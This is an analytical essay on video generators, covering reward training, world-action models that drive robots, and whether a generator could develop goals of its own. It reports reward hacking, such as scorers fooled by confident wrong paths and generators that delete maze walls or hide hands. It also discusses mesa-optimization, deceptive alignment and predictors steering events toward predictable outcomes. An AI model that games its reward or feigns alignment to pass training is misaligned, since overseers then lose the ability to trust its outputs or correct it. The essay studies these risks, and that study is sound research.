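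Liu and colleagues argue that reward training teaches general strategies, and some of their evidence is strong. After reward training on only easy 3D mazes, their model had an exact-path rate of 91.7% on hard ones, compared with 4.2% for the model trained only on solved examples. But on hard irregular mazes, whose curved paths prevent shortcuts based on grid coordinates, reward training lowered the rate from 54.2% to 20.8%. Reward training may therefore have strengthened skills that work on particular layouts instead of a general method for finding routes.

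Reward training also depends on what the model can already do. The same training gave poor results when applied directly to Wan2.2, because the model almost never produced a correct path, so there was little difference between its better and worse attempts. The model had to learn to imitate solved mazes before rewards could improve it.

Zhang and colleagues used rewards to make generated motion more physically accurate. Their generator continues five frames of a video in which an object rolls, falls, swings or collides. A program measures the distance between the object's position in each generated frame and its position in the real recording. The reward is the negative of the average distance, with extra weight on frames near a collision. The Wan2.2 model they started from had an average error of 162.8. Further ordinary training reduced this to 46.3, and adding reward training reduced it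 to 17.3. A version that returned to ordinary training on difficult clips reached 15.0.

Most of the improvement thus came from ordinary training, and probably from the extra opening frames, which show how the object is moving. The test set had only about 50 videos, with the same kinds of motion as the training clips. When the same generator was tested on Li and colleagues' PhysResponse scenes, objects covered only about 1% of the distance they should have, and the typical error in gravity was 140.3%, the worst of ten models. With its base model, objects covered 6% of the distance, and the gravity error was 94.9%. The test treated the reward-trained generator as one that starts from a picture, but Zhang's team had trained it to continue moving footage, so its poor result may come from the mismatched input rather than from a general effect of reward training.

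People's ratings can replace the measuring program. In *PhyWorld*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Wan2.2 model to prefer the better clip in each of 1,000 pairs, which people had rated for physical plausibility and other qualities. The model averaged 3.09 on a five-point physics scale, compared with 2.99 for the best competitor. The difference is small, and the team took the training ratings from the same benchmark it used for evaluation.

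### Clips that fool the scorer

Liu and colleagues also tried using a vision-language model to score whether the character had solved the maze. The generator learned to show characters moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths. The scorer rated these clips highly because it responded to signs of purposeful motion without checking the route. This is a particular problem for judging goal-directedness by how a clip looks, because training can strengthen the impression of purpose without bringing the character closer to solving its problem. A human viewer who doesn't check the walls might make the same mistake.

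A program that measures the path can also reward the wrong thing. Without the fidelity term, the generator sometimes removed walls in later frames, so the character's path scored highly in a maze that no longer matched the original. When Liu's team rewarded only arrival, the character reached the goal by roundabout routes. Even with the full reward, maze fidelity in Sokoban fell from 94.1% to 73.0% after training, which the researchers say needs further investigation.

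Zhang and colleagues report a less obvious form of reward gaming. Without extra weight on collisions, their generator tended to produce simple straight-line motion instead of difficult impacts. Yet adding the weight reduced the average error only from 15.4 to 15.0. Either the problem was rare, or a missing bounce barely changes the average because a collision takes up only a few frames.

A learned scorer may become unreliable as the generator changes. *CoRe* (2026) tested this with a scorer that stayed fixed during training. Without a constraint keeping the generator close to real videos, its clips began to blur around training step 15, developed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. Continuing the ordinary training loss alongside the reward prevented the collapse, but the generator still exploited the scorer. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while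 a measure of motion in the clips fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Halfway through, generated clips scored 0.753 and real ones 0.554.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such failures partly to the fact that the generator keeps changing while the scorer stays fixed. The results it lists include oversaturated colours, artificial textures and a loss of variety. In three-dimensional generation, an object may end up with several front faces, because the scorer rates flat images and each side scores well if it looks like a good front view.

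Several remedies exist. *CoRe* updates the scorer along with the generator. Liu's team found that penalizing movement away from the original model can also help. In regular mazes, the exact-path rate rose from 62.5% with no penalty to 66.7% with β = 0.1, with fewer unnecessary steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes SoliReward, a method that cleans up the scorer's training data. People often disagree about which of two videos is better, and the scorer can learn superficial shortcuts from that noise.

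### What the generator optimises

Reward training adjusts the network's settings to raise the average score of its clips. The trained generator doesn't have to calculate that score or compare possible clips. It runs the same kind of denoising steps as before, with settings that make high-scoring clips more likely. Guidance is closer to optimisation during generation, because each step moves the clip towards a better match with the prompt. But guidance only adjusts the next step and doesn't compare complete courses of action, so it isn't planning in the sense used here.

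Training optimises the score, so it helps the character succeed only when the scorer measures the character's success. A reward for elves that walk into lakes would work as well mathematically as one for elves that reach the gift. If training with the arrival reward made the gift move more often, the generator would earn higher rewards even though its characters had become worse at finding routes.

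A generator could become strongly goal-directed with respect to the score, by MacDermott and colleagues' measure. It still wouldn't have a goal of its own as defined here, because the scores in these experiments depend only on the clip. A score based on what viewers did afterwards would reward effects beyond the clip. Nor would the generator have to favour the same character every time. If it is rewarded for matching the prompt, it should favour the shooter when the prompt is "he scores" and the defender when it is "he blocks the shot".

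## Turning generated video into action

Characters in a generated video can affect more than its viewers if a program copies their movements onto a real machine. In early 2024, OpenAI reported that its first Sora model could control the player in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The demonstration was generated video, so Sora wasn't playing the actual game. *OpenAI's Sora is an agent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how it could.

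### Reading key presses off the picture

The method starts with one second of real Minecraft footage that has a keyboard and mouse drawn along the bottom, where each key turns black while the player presses it. Some streamers show a display like this, so Sora's training data may include it. The game pauses while Sora generates the next tenth of a second of video. A program checks the colour of each key in the last generated frame, holds down the black ones in the real game for a tenth of a second, and pauses the game again. It then adds the new real footage to the old, and Sora continues from there. A prompt such as "building a house" sets the player's task.

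Sora could also generate up to a minute of house-building each time, and the program would use only the key presses a tenth of a second into the clip. Given several such clips, the program could choose the key presses most common among the depicted players. This isn't planning, because the program doesn't check which players finish the house.

The prompt can still improve the choice of action. Suppose that players in the training videos use two methods equally often, a safe one that works 90% of the time and a risky one that works 30% of the time. Copying them at random succeeds 60% of the time. If the prompt describes a player who succeeds, an ideal generator shows the safe method in 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of clips, and copying those clips succeeds 75% of the time. A planner that compared the methods would always use the safe one and succeed 90% of the time. The improvement from prompting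 also depends on the clips showing accurate success rates. If the generator shows the risky method working as often as the safe one, prompting for success no longer favours either, and the real success rate falls back to 60%.

Readers objected to the essay's original title, which called Sora "agent-complete". One pointed out that a complete system would have to handle every task that requires agency, not just many. The author had in mind something like a solver for one hard class of logic problems, which people can use on other classes by translating those problems into the first class. The author changed the title and conceded that the most accurate one would be that Sora "can be transformed into an agent without additional training". That claim is about Sora combined with another program, and the author had no access to Sora to test it.

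Another commenter argued that watching someone ski doesn't teach you to ski, and that Sora would be better at faking a record-breaking game than at playing one. This is a serious problem for the method, since a fake can look convincing even if the keys shown on screen don't match the player's movements. A third asked whether a system that needs to be given a task is an agent at all, and someone replied that people didn't choose their hunger either.

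The most important objection here is about how the system chooses its actions. The commenter who raised it thought an agent considers possible actions and picks among them by their expected consequences, relying as little as possible on imitation. Sora had only learned to predict video, so the commenter didn't expect it to do this. The essay's loop doesn't settle the question, because a generator could produce a sensible next key press either by planning or by copying familiar play.

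The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a simpler construction that needs no keyboard in the picture, only a list of the available actions. The program gives Sora the current state of the game and a prompt such as "A very skilled player creating a diamond", and keeps the next generated frame. It then adds each action in turn to the prompt, as in "The player moves left", and generates a frame for each. The chosen action is

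a* = the action a that minimises distance(x_goal, x_a)

where x_goal is the frame generated without a named action and x_a is the frame generated with action a. If two actions lead to nearly the same frame, the program generates further ahead until their results differ.

This method compares actions to identify which one the depicted player is taking, not which one is most likely to produce a diamond. It also works only if the named action changes the picture more than chance does. Different seeds gave the elf very different routes in the same maze, so the program would probably need to use the same seed for every frame or average over many seeds.

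### From a camera image to a motor command

Ordinary footage of a robot arm doesn't show which commands its motors received. An inverse dynamics model fills this gap. It is a network that takes successive frames and infers the action that led from one to the next. In a loop with the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", the process goes like this:

1. A camera photographs the scene, and the program gives this picture to the generator as the first frame, along with the instruction.
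2. The generator produces a short clip of the robot's own arm lifting the cup to the shelf.
3. The inverse dynamics model takes each pair of neighbouring frames and outputs a movement of the joints, so 16 frames give 15 movements.
4. The motors carry out some or all of these movements.
5. The camera takes a new picture, and the generator starts again from there.

Training the inverse dynamics model requires recordings that include the motor commands, but the robot doesn't have to do anything useful in them. An arm waving about is enough to show how commands change the picture. If the inverse dynamics model never receives the instruction, all its information about the goal has to come from the generated frames.

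The robot can copy only its own movements from the generated clip. If the clip shows the cup sliding across the table to meet the gripper, the real gripper closes on empty air. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models in robotics, lists poor instruction following and objects that appear, vanish or deform among the main obstacles to using these models.

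This design goes back to UniPi, which Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. In their main test, a simulated arm had to paint a white block by dropping it in a bowl, then put it in a particular place or beside another block. They trained the generator on 200,000 videos of a scripted robot and kept 30% of the instructions for testing. On these, UniPi succeeded 60.1% of the time at putting a block in a given place and 46.1% at positioning it relative to another object, compared with 13.2% and 9.6% for the best alternatives. One of these used the same kind of denoising to generate joint movements without pictures, so the pictures seem to have helped.

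The new instructions combined familiar colours and positions in new ways, and video generators also handled new combinations of familiar elements well in the physics experiments. In a harder test, Du and his colleagues trained UniPi on ten tasks and tested it on three others. It succeeded between 45.7% and 75.5% of the time, while no alternative exceeded 21.7%.

The paper also reports a 77.1% success rate in a "real environment", but no robot moved in that test. The team generated videos from pictures of a real robot's workspace, and a classifier judged from the last frame whether the task had succeeded. A clip in which a block jumped into the bowl by itself could therefore have counted as a success.

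Du and colleagues call the generator a planner. It first generates a few widely spaced frames and then fills in the ones between, as a planner might settle the main stages of a route before the details. But UniPi samples one clip and executes it, rather than comparing several to see which reach the goal. The experiments also didn't use the full loop of looking again and replanning, because a realistic video could take a minute to generate. The robot carried out all the movements from a single clip, so it couldn't recover if it dropped a block.

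### Predicting video and action together

Newer systems often merge the generator with the inverse dynamics model. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four ways to connect video prediction with action. A system can predict the future and then choose actions based on that prediction, choose actions based on a video network's internal features, generate video and actions together, or use video prediction only during training. Systems that generate video and actions together are world-action models in the narrow sense.

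*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, an example from NVIDIA. The researchers started from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 and trained it further on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control. The network denoises video and motor commands together in chunks of 1.6 seconds. After each chunk, the program replaces the generated frames in the network's memory with real ones from the camera, so errors in the pictures don't accumulate. Faster hardware and shortcuts reduced the time needed to generate each chunk from 5.7 seconds to 0.15, fast enough to recompute the commands about seven times a second.

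Ye and colleagues write the joint prediction as a product:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | past, video)

The two factors are a video generator and an inverse dynamics model. By the rules of probability, the inverse dynamics model should also be conditioned on the instruction, so leaving it out assumes that the instruction adds nothing once the future video is known. In DreamZero itself, the instruction is available throughout the network, so information about the goal can reach the motor commands without passing through the predicted video. The video and commands are also generated together, so each can influence the other.

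The team compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands. On ten tasks that were not in the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero completed 39.5% of the steps on average, compared with 16.3% for the best alternative. It did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%). The alternatives often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

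The team also trained a version for a different, one-armed robot. In two attempts at each of 20 unfamiliar tasks, it completed 49% of the steps but finished the task in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). Two competing models finished in five (12.5%) and three (7.5%). With so few attempts, the differences between the models are uncertain.

Ye's team reports that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video, which the robot then carried out faithfully. This suggests the depicted robot's behaviour determines the real robot's behaviour. However, they give examples rather than a count, and a match between video and movement doesn't show that one causes the other. The same network produces both, so an earlier computation could cause the errors in both.

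### Acting without finishing the video

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested this connection more directly. They built two versions of a model that joins a video network, Wan2.2-5B, to a smaller action network for motor commands. The video network learned to predict future frames in both versions, but the action network can read the part that deals with those frames in only one.

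On tasks practised in training, the two versions succeeded 97.8% and 96.9% of the time. On tasks for which training had included videos but no motor commands, the version with access to the predicted future succeeded 69.9% of the time and the other only 5.9%. On tasks for which training had included neither, the rates were 6.3% and 2.1%. The predicted future therefore helps mainly on tasks the system has seen but never performed.

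The researchers then stopped denoising the video early but generated the motor commands as usual. On one group of tasks seen only in videos, a single pass over pure noise raised success by 89.8 percentage points over the version without access. Nine more passes, which would have turned the noise into a clear video, added at most 0.8 points. This result led the researchers to build Simple-WAM, which makes one pass and never finishes the video. Its success rate was 73.6% on the full set of tasks seen only in videos. On a real robot, adding videos of an unfamiliar sorting task to the training data raised success on that task from 2.2% to 87.8%.

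The clean-sample estimate from that single pass would be blurry, but the activations contain enough information for the action network to choose suitable movements. This fits the maze finding that much of a route forms in the first few denoising steps.

Blocking access to the generator's activations changed what a robot did, so those activations influence the robot's behaviour. The search for goals inside generators had lacked this evidence. But Zhou and colleagues blocked all information about the future at once, including where objects would be and how the arm would move. To isolate a goal, they could adapt the swap of ball and stick by taking first-pass activations from a run with the instruction "pick up the ball" and inserting them into a run where the robot is about to pick up a stick. The action network also receives the instruction directly, so it would need a neutral one such as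 "pick up a toy".

*ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a weakness of joint models. They usually tie the video and the motor commands to the same short period, although predicting a scene and correcting a grip naturally happen at different speeds. DreamZero's memory covers about 6.6 seconds, so when it folds a shirt, it depends on the instruction and the half-folded shirt to show what remains to be done.

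### Specifying the goal with a picture or a video

An instruction in words can leave out exactly where an object should go. In *Envision*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one network to edit the camera image so that it shows the finished task, such as a bottle on the right side of the table, and a second to generate the video between the two pictures. They argue that generators working only from a starting picture tend to drift away from the goal. People can inspect the goal picture before the robot moves, and could change the goal by substituting another picture. The Sora essay contains a simpler version of this idea, in which Sora fills in the video between the start of a Super Mario level and a frame from a minute later.

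*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a video of a person doing the task. The robot has to achieve the same result with a different body and often different objects. On seven simulated tasks it was not trained on, the system succeeded 47.0% of the time, 29.5 percentage points more than the strongest comparable model.

During development, the team found that a model could learn to ignore the video of the person. For familiar tasks, the robot's recent movements and the written instruction were often enough to predict the next chunk. The counter in the two-door room worked for the same reason. The team therefore also trained the network to predict several later chunks, for which recent movement is a poorer guide. If this works as intended, predicting further ahead makes information about the goal more useful.

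Some systems use a goal without a picture of it. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes LaWAM, which predicts a compressed representation of the next subgoal and acts on it. It also describes CAPE, which predicts the results of several possible action sequences and compares them with a representation of the goal. This is planning in the full sense, but a procedure built around the predictions makes the comparison.

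### A language model in charge of the generator

One commenter on the Sora essay suggested having a language model decide what to visualise, Sora generate the video, and a vision model extract the outcome. VideoGen-Agent, from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), has a similar structure, but it uses the results to make better videos rather than to act in the physical world.

A language model that can also process images receives the user's request and chooses among tools. It can search the web for the steps of a tai chi movement, look up pictures of a named person, or run a physics simulation and give the resulting motion to a video generator. After generating a clip, it can use an object detector to check whether a requested cricket ball appears, and regenerate the clip if it doesn't. For a sequence of events, it makes one shot at a time, starting each from the last frame of the previous one.

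The team first trained the language model on 16,000 examples of larger models using the tools. It then trained the language model with rewards, leaving the video generators unchanged. Half of the reward depended on how well the clip met the request, 40% on suitable use of tools and 10% on correctly written commands. On 600 difficult prompts, the base generator alone scored 56.5 out of 100. The score rose to 57.3 when an untrained language model rewrote the prompts, and to 64.1 with a fixed sequence of tools. The fully trained system scored 75.6.

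The system's score rose to 86.1 when the researchers replaced its video generators with better ones, without further training. The strongest generator scored 73.2 on its own. The same model that judged clips during reward training gave these scores, so they may favour habits that it rates highly. People also preferred the upgraded system to the strongest single generator in 84.3% of comparisons. But the system could search for information and make several attempts, while the single generator had only one.

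Swapping the video generator helps to locate the goal. If the language model can work towards the same request with a generator it never used in training, the part of the system that keeps track of the request doesn't depend on a particular generator. The goals of the characters in the clip are separate from the language model's. For example, if a user asks for a thief who fails to open a safe, the language model succeeds by getting a clip that shows the thief failing.

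### Where each system keeps its goal

In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, classifies world models by their output. A renderer produces pictures, a simulator produces a usable description of the scene's geometry and physics, and a planner produces actions. This use of "simulator" is narrower than the one in the debate about language models. A normal video generator is only a renderer here, because its buildings may look right from above but wrong when the camera moves down to street level.

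These categories correspond to parts of a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a new observation. A renderer takes actions and produces observations, and a planner does roughly the reverse. A network's category can change with its use. Wan2.1 began as a renderer, and NVIDIA made it the core of a planner by training it further and adding inputs and outputs for the robot. In World Labs' description, a planner receives its goal as an input, and any system that outputs actions counts as a planner whether or not it compares alternatives. The categories are useful for sorting products, but they don't show how a system uses its goal.

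| System | What specifies the goal | What produces the behaviour | What compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard loop with Sora | Prompt | Depicted player | Nothing, or a vote among clips |
| UniPi | Instruction | Depicted robot | Nothing |
| *Envision* | Instruction, then a generated picture | Depicted hand or robot | Nothing |
| DreamZero | Instruction, repeated for every chunk | Video and commands generated together | No separate part |
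| Simple-WAM | Instruction | Action network, using one pass of the video network | No separate part |
| CAPE | Goal representation | Chosen sequence of actions | Procedure that compares predictions with the goal |
| Search among maze clips | Location of the gift | Depicted elf | Verifier |
| VideoGen-Agent | User's request | Language model's choice of tools | Language model, with help from the tools |

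In all eight systems, the goal comes from outside the generator, but the generator may still represent it. In UniPi, the words "put a red block right of a cyan block" have to influence the depicted arm somehow, and the network might convert them into a state that stands for the finished arrangement. The table shows only where people enter the goal and which components act on it.

### A simulator in use or an agent?

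On one reading, these loops only use a simulator, in the broad sense. The same generator would show the robot taking the cup off the shelf if the instruction asked for that. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) sets out a framework that suits this reading. An agent chooses actions and a world model predicts their results and rewards, so the agent can practise with fewer resources than it would need in the real world. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is separate from the model it practises in.

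In CAPE and in the search among maze clips, the generator or predictor supplies possible futures and another component chooses among them. UniPi has no separate component that chooses. Its generator receives an instruction and shows what to do, whereas Yang's world model receives an action and predicts what follows. Without the generator, UniPi would have only a network that translates pictures into joint movements, and nothing would decide that the cup should go on the shelf by one route rather than another.

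On the other reading, the whole loop is an agent whose policy is the depicted behaviour. It observes the world, acts on it, and changes its actions when its observations change. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness fits this case better than a drawn maze, because the system outputs only the movement and the world determines whether the cup ends up on the shelf. A robot that reliably gets the cup there under varied conditions would score highly for that outcome.

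The second reading describes UniPi and DreamZero better, with some qualifications. UniPi's experiments ran each clip to the end without new observations, which makes it a rather poor agent. Simple-WAM acts without producing a finished picture of a robot, so its policy depends on the video network's activations and not on visible behaviour. The agent in this reading is the whole loop. DreamZero's program supplies the instruction again for every chunk, and the goal may last only as long as the program keeps doing so.

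Researchers could test this by removing the instruction halfway through a task. A robot that has picked up a cup would probably finish putting it down, because the next step can be predicted from the last few seconds of video. If it first had to leave the cup and clear the shelf, and this took longer than DreamZero's memory covers, it might not return to the cup. If it did return, that could be because anyone who saw a cup near an empty shelf would expect the cup to go on it, so the researchers would need a second object that is equally likely to go on the shelf.

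The objection about choosing by consequences needs a different test. Suppose a robot has to get a spoon out of a drawer that looks ordinary but opens only when pushed. A system that has learned what people usually do would pull the handle. After a failed pull, the next generated clip might show another pull or a push, since people in recordings also try something else when a drawer sticks. DreamZero's memory covers less than seven seconds, so it would soon lose the record of its failed attempts and could go back to pulling. To tell learned persistence from a choice based on consequences, researchers could give the system a longer memory and show it beforehand that pushing opens the drawer. If it then pushed on the first attempt, and pulled after a demonstration in which pulling worked, the expected result would be affecting its choice, unless it was just copying the demonstrated movement.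 To guard against copying, the robot should start with its gripper full, so that it has to find another way to push.

World Labs cautions that almost all impressive robot demonstrations have taken place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few kinds of object and short tasks. Ye's team tested DreamZero in surroundings and with objects that were unfamiliar to it, but the tasks were short. A short task rarely requires a robot to keep pursuing a goal after an interruption or to give up a method that has stopped working, so success on it is compatible with both readings.

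## Whether a character's goal could come to steer the generator

A robot depicted in a video can move a real robot, but only because people built a program that makes the real one copy the depicted one's movements. Some writers on alignment worry that something similar could happen inside a network without anyone arranging it. If a generator contains machinery that computes how a depicted terrier gets to its ball, that machinery might come to select whole clips for their effects on the people or machines that receive them, which would give the generator a goal of its own.

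Several things would have to change for a character's goal to steer the generator. The network would first need machinery that turns a goal and a layout into a course of action, and the maze experiments leave open whether any generator has it. The machinery would then need a goal that concerns something outside the clip, such as whether the viewer orders another one. The terrier's ball exists only in the clip, so a stronger desire for the ball would not become a goal of this kind. The machinery would also have to control more than the terrier's legs, because a viewer responds to the whole clip. Finally, the network would need some information about how its output affects the world.

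When the gift moved to the elf in Newman and colleagues' mazes, the elf's success seemed to shape the rest of the scene. But only things inside the clip changed, so the elf's goal had not taken control of the generator.

### What the denoising loss rewards

During ordinary training, the program only compares the network's velocities with the correct ones. It doesn't finish the clips, and nobody watches them, so a setting that made finished clips more persuasive would not reduce the error.

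We can write this down by letting θ stand for the network's settings, D for the collection of training clips and L for the average error. If the settings could influence the clips, a small change in θ would affect the error in two ways:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂D) · (dD/dθ)

The first term is the effect of matching the existing clips better or worse. The second is the effect of changing the clips themselves, for example by making the world easier to predict. If people made all the recordings before training began, dD/dθ is zero, so the second term is also zero.

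Newer training methods can alter the network's input without changing where the correct answer comes from. *RynnUnify* (2026), which describes a model for robots, uses the same loss as NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 generator. The training program damages some of the input frames so that the network learns to continue from imperfect footage. But the correct answer still comes from the original recording, whatever the network outputs.

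Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They treat image and video models as predictors of what a camera would record, and describe this kind of training as myopic, at least on its face. This training also gives a network little reason to learn what it is or who uses it, and without that knowledge it could hardly choose clips for their effects. They don't expect this ignorance to be permanent, because understanding its own place in the world eventually helps a network predict.

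Another obstacle is that characters have different goals. If the network's route-finding machinery always aimed for a ball, it would predict the wrong path for recordings in which a dog goes for a stick. Training therefore favours machinery that gets its goal separately for each clip. When the clip ends, the program normally discards the activations that held the goal.

The lack of memory between clips would interrupt a plan that needed several clips, but it wouldn't stop a tendency built into the network's weights, which would return in every clip. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes such a tendency in itself. Training would tend to remove one that made predictions worse, but not one that appeared only in situations absent from the training clips. The argument gives no reason to expect a character's goal to take over the generator as a result of this stage of training, but it doesn't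 make that impossible.

### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one way it might happen anyway. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network often isn't one either. But if searching is a good way to do the task, training might produce a network that searches, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The paper stresses that this means a network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside the network.

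They use a simple model to explain when this would pay. Training has a total search effort P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. There are N kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. The network does x bits of searching itself in each situation, and building a network that can do this costs training f(x) bits. The best x maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x

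Say P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With five kinds of situation, a network that doesn't search gets 200 bits of help from training in each, while one that searches as much as possible gets 100 bits from its search. With 50 kinds of situation, the first network gets 20 bits and the second still gets 100. More variety makes it more worthwhile to build a network that searches.

Video is enormously varied and full of people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something like human judgment, which a network could reuse for searching. Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze.

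The 2019 paper also describes factors that make learned search less likely. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it can be more efficient to find good heuristics during training than to search at run time. Training also improves a network through small changes, and a partly formed search procedure may be useless.

Storing intermediate results would make searching easier. A generator could apparently store them in the noisy latents it passes from one denoising step to the next, but the basic loss doesn't train it to do so. The latents in training come from real clips, so the network is never trained to read something it wrote a step earlier.

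Even if a generator learned to search, its objective could be wrong for the task and yet concern only the clip. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things instead, and nobody would notice until it encountered a blue door. Similarly, because characters in recordings often succeed, a video generator might learn to search for clips in which somebody gets what they want. That could explain why MiraBench's robot lifted the milk carton against its prompt, although copying the usual ending explains it just as well.

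A network could also have a goal outside the clip and predict well only because that helps it get through training, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues argued that this is less likely for predictors than for systems trained to satisfy people's preferences. Preferences are complicated, so a network with some short goal that infers what its trainers want might be simpler than one with those preferences built in. But "predict the recording" is already a short goal, so a deceptive predictor would be little simpler than an honest one. This argument is weakened by the fact that the network must also represent how recordings get made, and the paper leaves open how complicated that is.

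The same authors think predicting people requires machinery for long-term planning, which training might repurpose. This worry seems smaller for short clips, because what a woman does in five seconds of crossing a kitchen depends very little on her plans for next year. Learning about such plans would help a text predictor more, since it trains on diaries and business plans. This argument would be weaker for longer videos.

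These are all theoretical arguments. The 2019 paper deliberately gives no experimental examples of its own, partly because nobody could easily tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. It anticipates the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

### Rewards for what happens after the clip

Hubinger and colleagues consider repurposing especially likely under reward training. If training rewards a model for being helpful, the model might at first predict what a helpful character would do. But it no longer needs everything it uses to depict people in general, so training could remove most of that and leave the part that works out how to reach a goal. That part would then choose the model's outputs directly.

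Alternatively, the model may remain a predictor, with the reward only narrowing what it predicts. If a scorer gives 1 to pictures with a cat in them and 0 to the rest, a predictor can get the highest score by showing scenes that contain cats. The 2023 paper calls this plausible but uncertain, and suggests making it more likely by penalising movement away from the original model or mixing in ordinary training, as *CoRe* does with its video generator.

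In both cases, the reward favours effects beyond the clip only if it depends on them. *EgoForge* (2026) rewards a generator of first-person videos for completing the requested goal in the generated video. The reward also scores the consistency of the scene, the order of events and the picture quality. A video of a hand putting a cup on a shelf can earn the reward without any real cup having moved.

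A company could instead reward clips that people watch to the end. If viewers finished 80% of clips with cats and 40% of clips with dogs, the generator would learn to add cats wherever the prompt allowed it. This might be only a habit, or the generator might be choosing animals for their effect on viewers. The earlier test with a note about the viewer would settle which. If the note described people who prefer dogs, a generator with the habit would keep adding cats, while one that chose animals for their effect would switch to dogs.

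Unlike training with one kind of audience, training with many audiences, each described in the prompt, would reward that switch and so be more likely to produce a goal that concerns viewers. The generator could still succeed by learning a list of which animal suits which audience, so the test would need an audience unlike any from training.

A generator could learn all this without using any machinery for its characters' goals, since choosing a cat over a dog doesn't involve finding a route. A character's goal and the generator's are closer in a world-action model rewarded for real success. There the depicted arm and the real arm have the same task, and training would strengthen whatever gets the cup onto the shelf. People would have chosen that goal, so the worrying case would be a robot that learned a slightly different one, like the agent that sought red things, and pursued it where the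 two conflict.

### Generators that run on their own output

A generator that produces a long video in sequence influences its own later input. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a more agentic model might choose early predictions that make later ones easier. For example, a generator showing a crowded street could turn the camera towards a blank wall, which is easier to predict.

If the loss compares each chunk with a recording of the street, turning the camera to the wall increases the error. If a scorer instead judges the generator's own video, turning can improve the score. Suppose the scorer deducts 1 point per chunk for faults in the crowd, 0.1 per chunk for faults in the wall, and 3 for a chunk with a sudden camera turn. Over twenty chunks, staying on the street loses 20 points, while turning in the first chunk and then showing the wall loses 3 + 19 × 0.1 = 4.9. Training on the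 total would favour the turn, but training that credited each chunk only with its own score would not, because the chunk with the turn loses 3 points and a chunk of street loses 1.

Something like this happened with an image generator that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. During training, a second network scored its pictures on how real they looked. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, so the generator could score better by hiding them, although nobody had intended this. This is evidence that a generator can learn to avoid difficult subjects when it influences what is scored. But hiding the hands affected only the picture and its score, and a simple drawing habit is enough to explain it.

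Users of an interactive generator choose each key press after seeing the result of the last one. A generator that showed long, empty corridors might get users to walk straight ahead, which would make the next frames easier to produce. Training on recorded games doesn't reward this, because the recorded player presses the same keys whatever the network outputs. To reward it, the developers would have to train on live sessions and give early frames credit for how well later ones turned out.

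The generator would also need to keep track of how the user responds. The 2019 paper lists stored information among the factors that favour learned search, and says that networks that keep such information between sessions were purely hypothetical at the time. A generator whose memory covers a few seconds can't use what a user did a minute ago. More memory would remove this limit, but wouldn't by itself give the generator the goal of influencing anyone.

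A drift towards blank walls wouldn't be enough to show that the scoring used in training was the cause, because accumulated errors can also simplify a long video. Researchers could test this by retraining the generator with a scorer that penalised errors in walls as heavily as errors in crowds. If the drift disappeared, the old scoring had probably caused it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

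Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a general prediction machine that might steer events towards outcomes it can predict. The forum page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, which lists the story, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely by affecting its surroundings.

This could happen with a video generator only if people used it to forecast real events. A town might, for example, ask it for tomorrow's footage from a camera in the main square and publish the clip. If the clip showed a crowd, people would come to join it, and the clip would be right 90% of the time. If it showed an empty square, people would stay at home, and it would be right 99% of the time. A generator that chose its clip for accuracy would show the empty square, even if the town had hoped for a crowd.

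Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with share prices, where predicting a fall can cause one by making people sell. They worry that a predictor would favour whatever future is easiest to predict, which might not be one that people want. But they also explain why we can't tell from the training loss whether a predictor would do this. The network's forecasts had no influence on the events in historical recordings, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking such influence into account. How it behaves when its forecasts can influence events depends on how it generalises beyond its training.

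The generator might not need to know much about itself to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an essay that builds on Demski's story, argues that a predictor with only a vague, outside view of itself could produce them just by believing in extremely accurate predictors.

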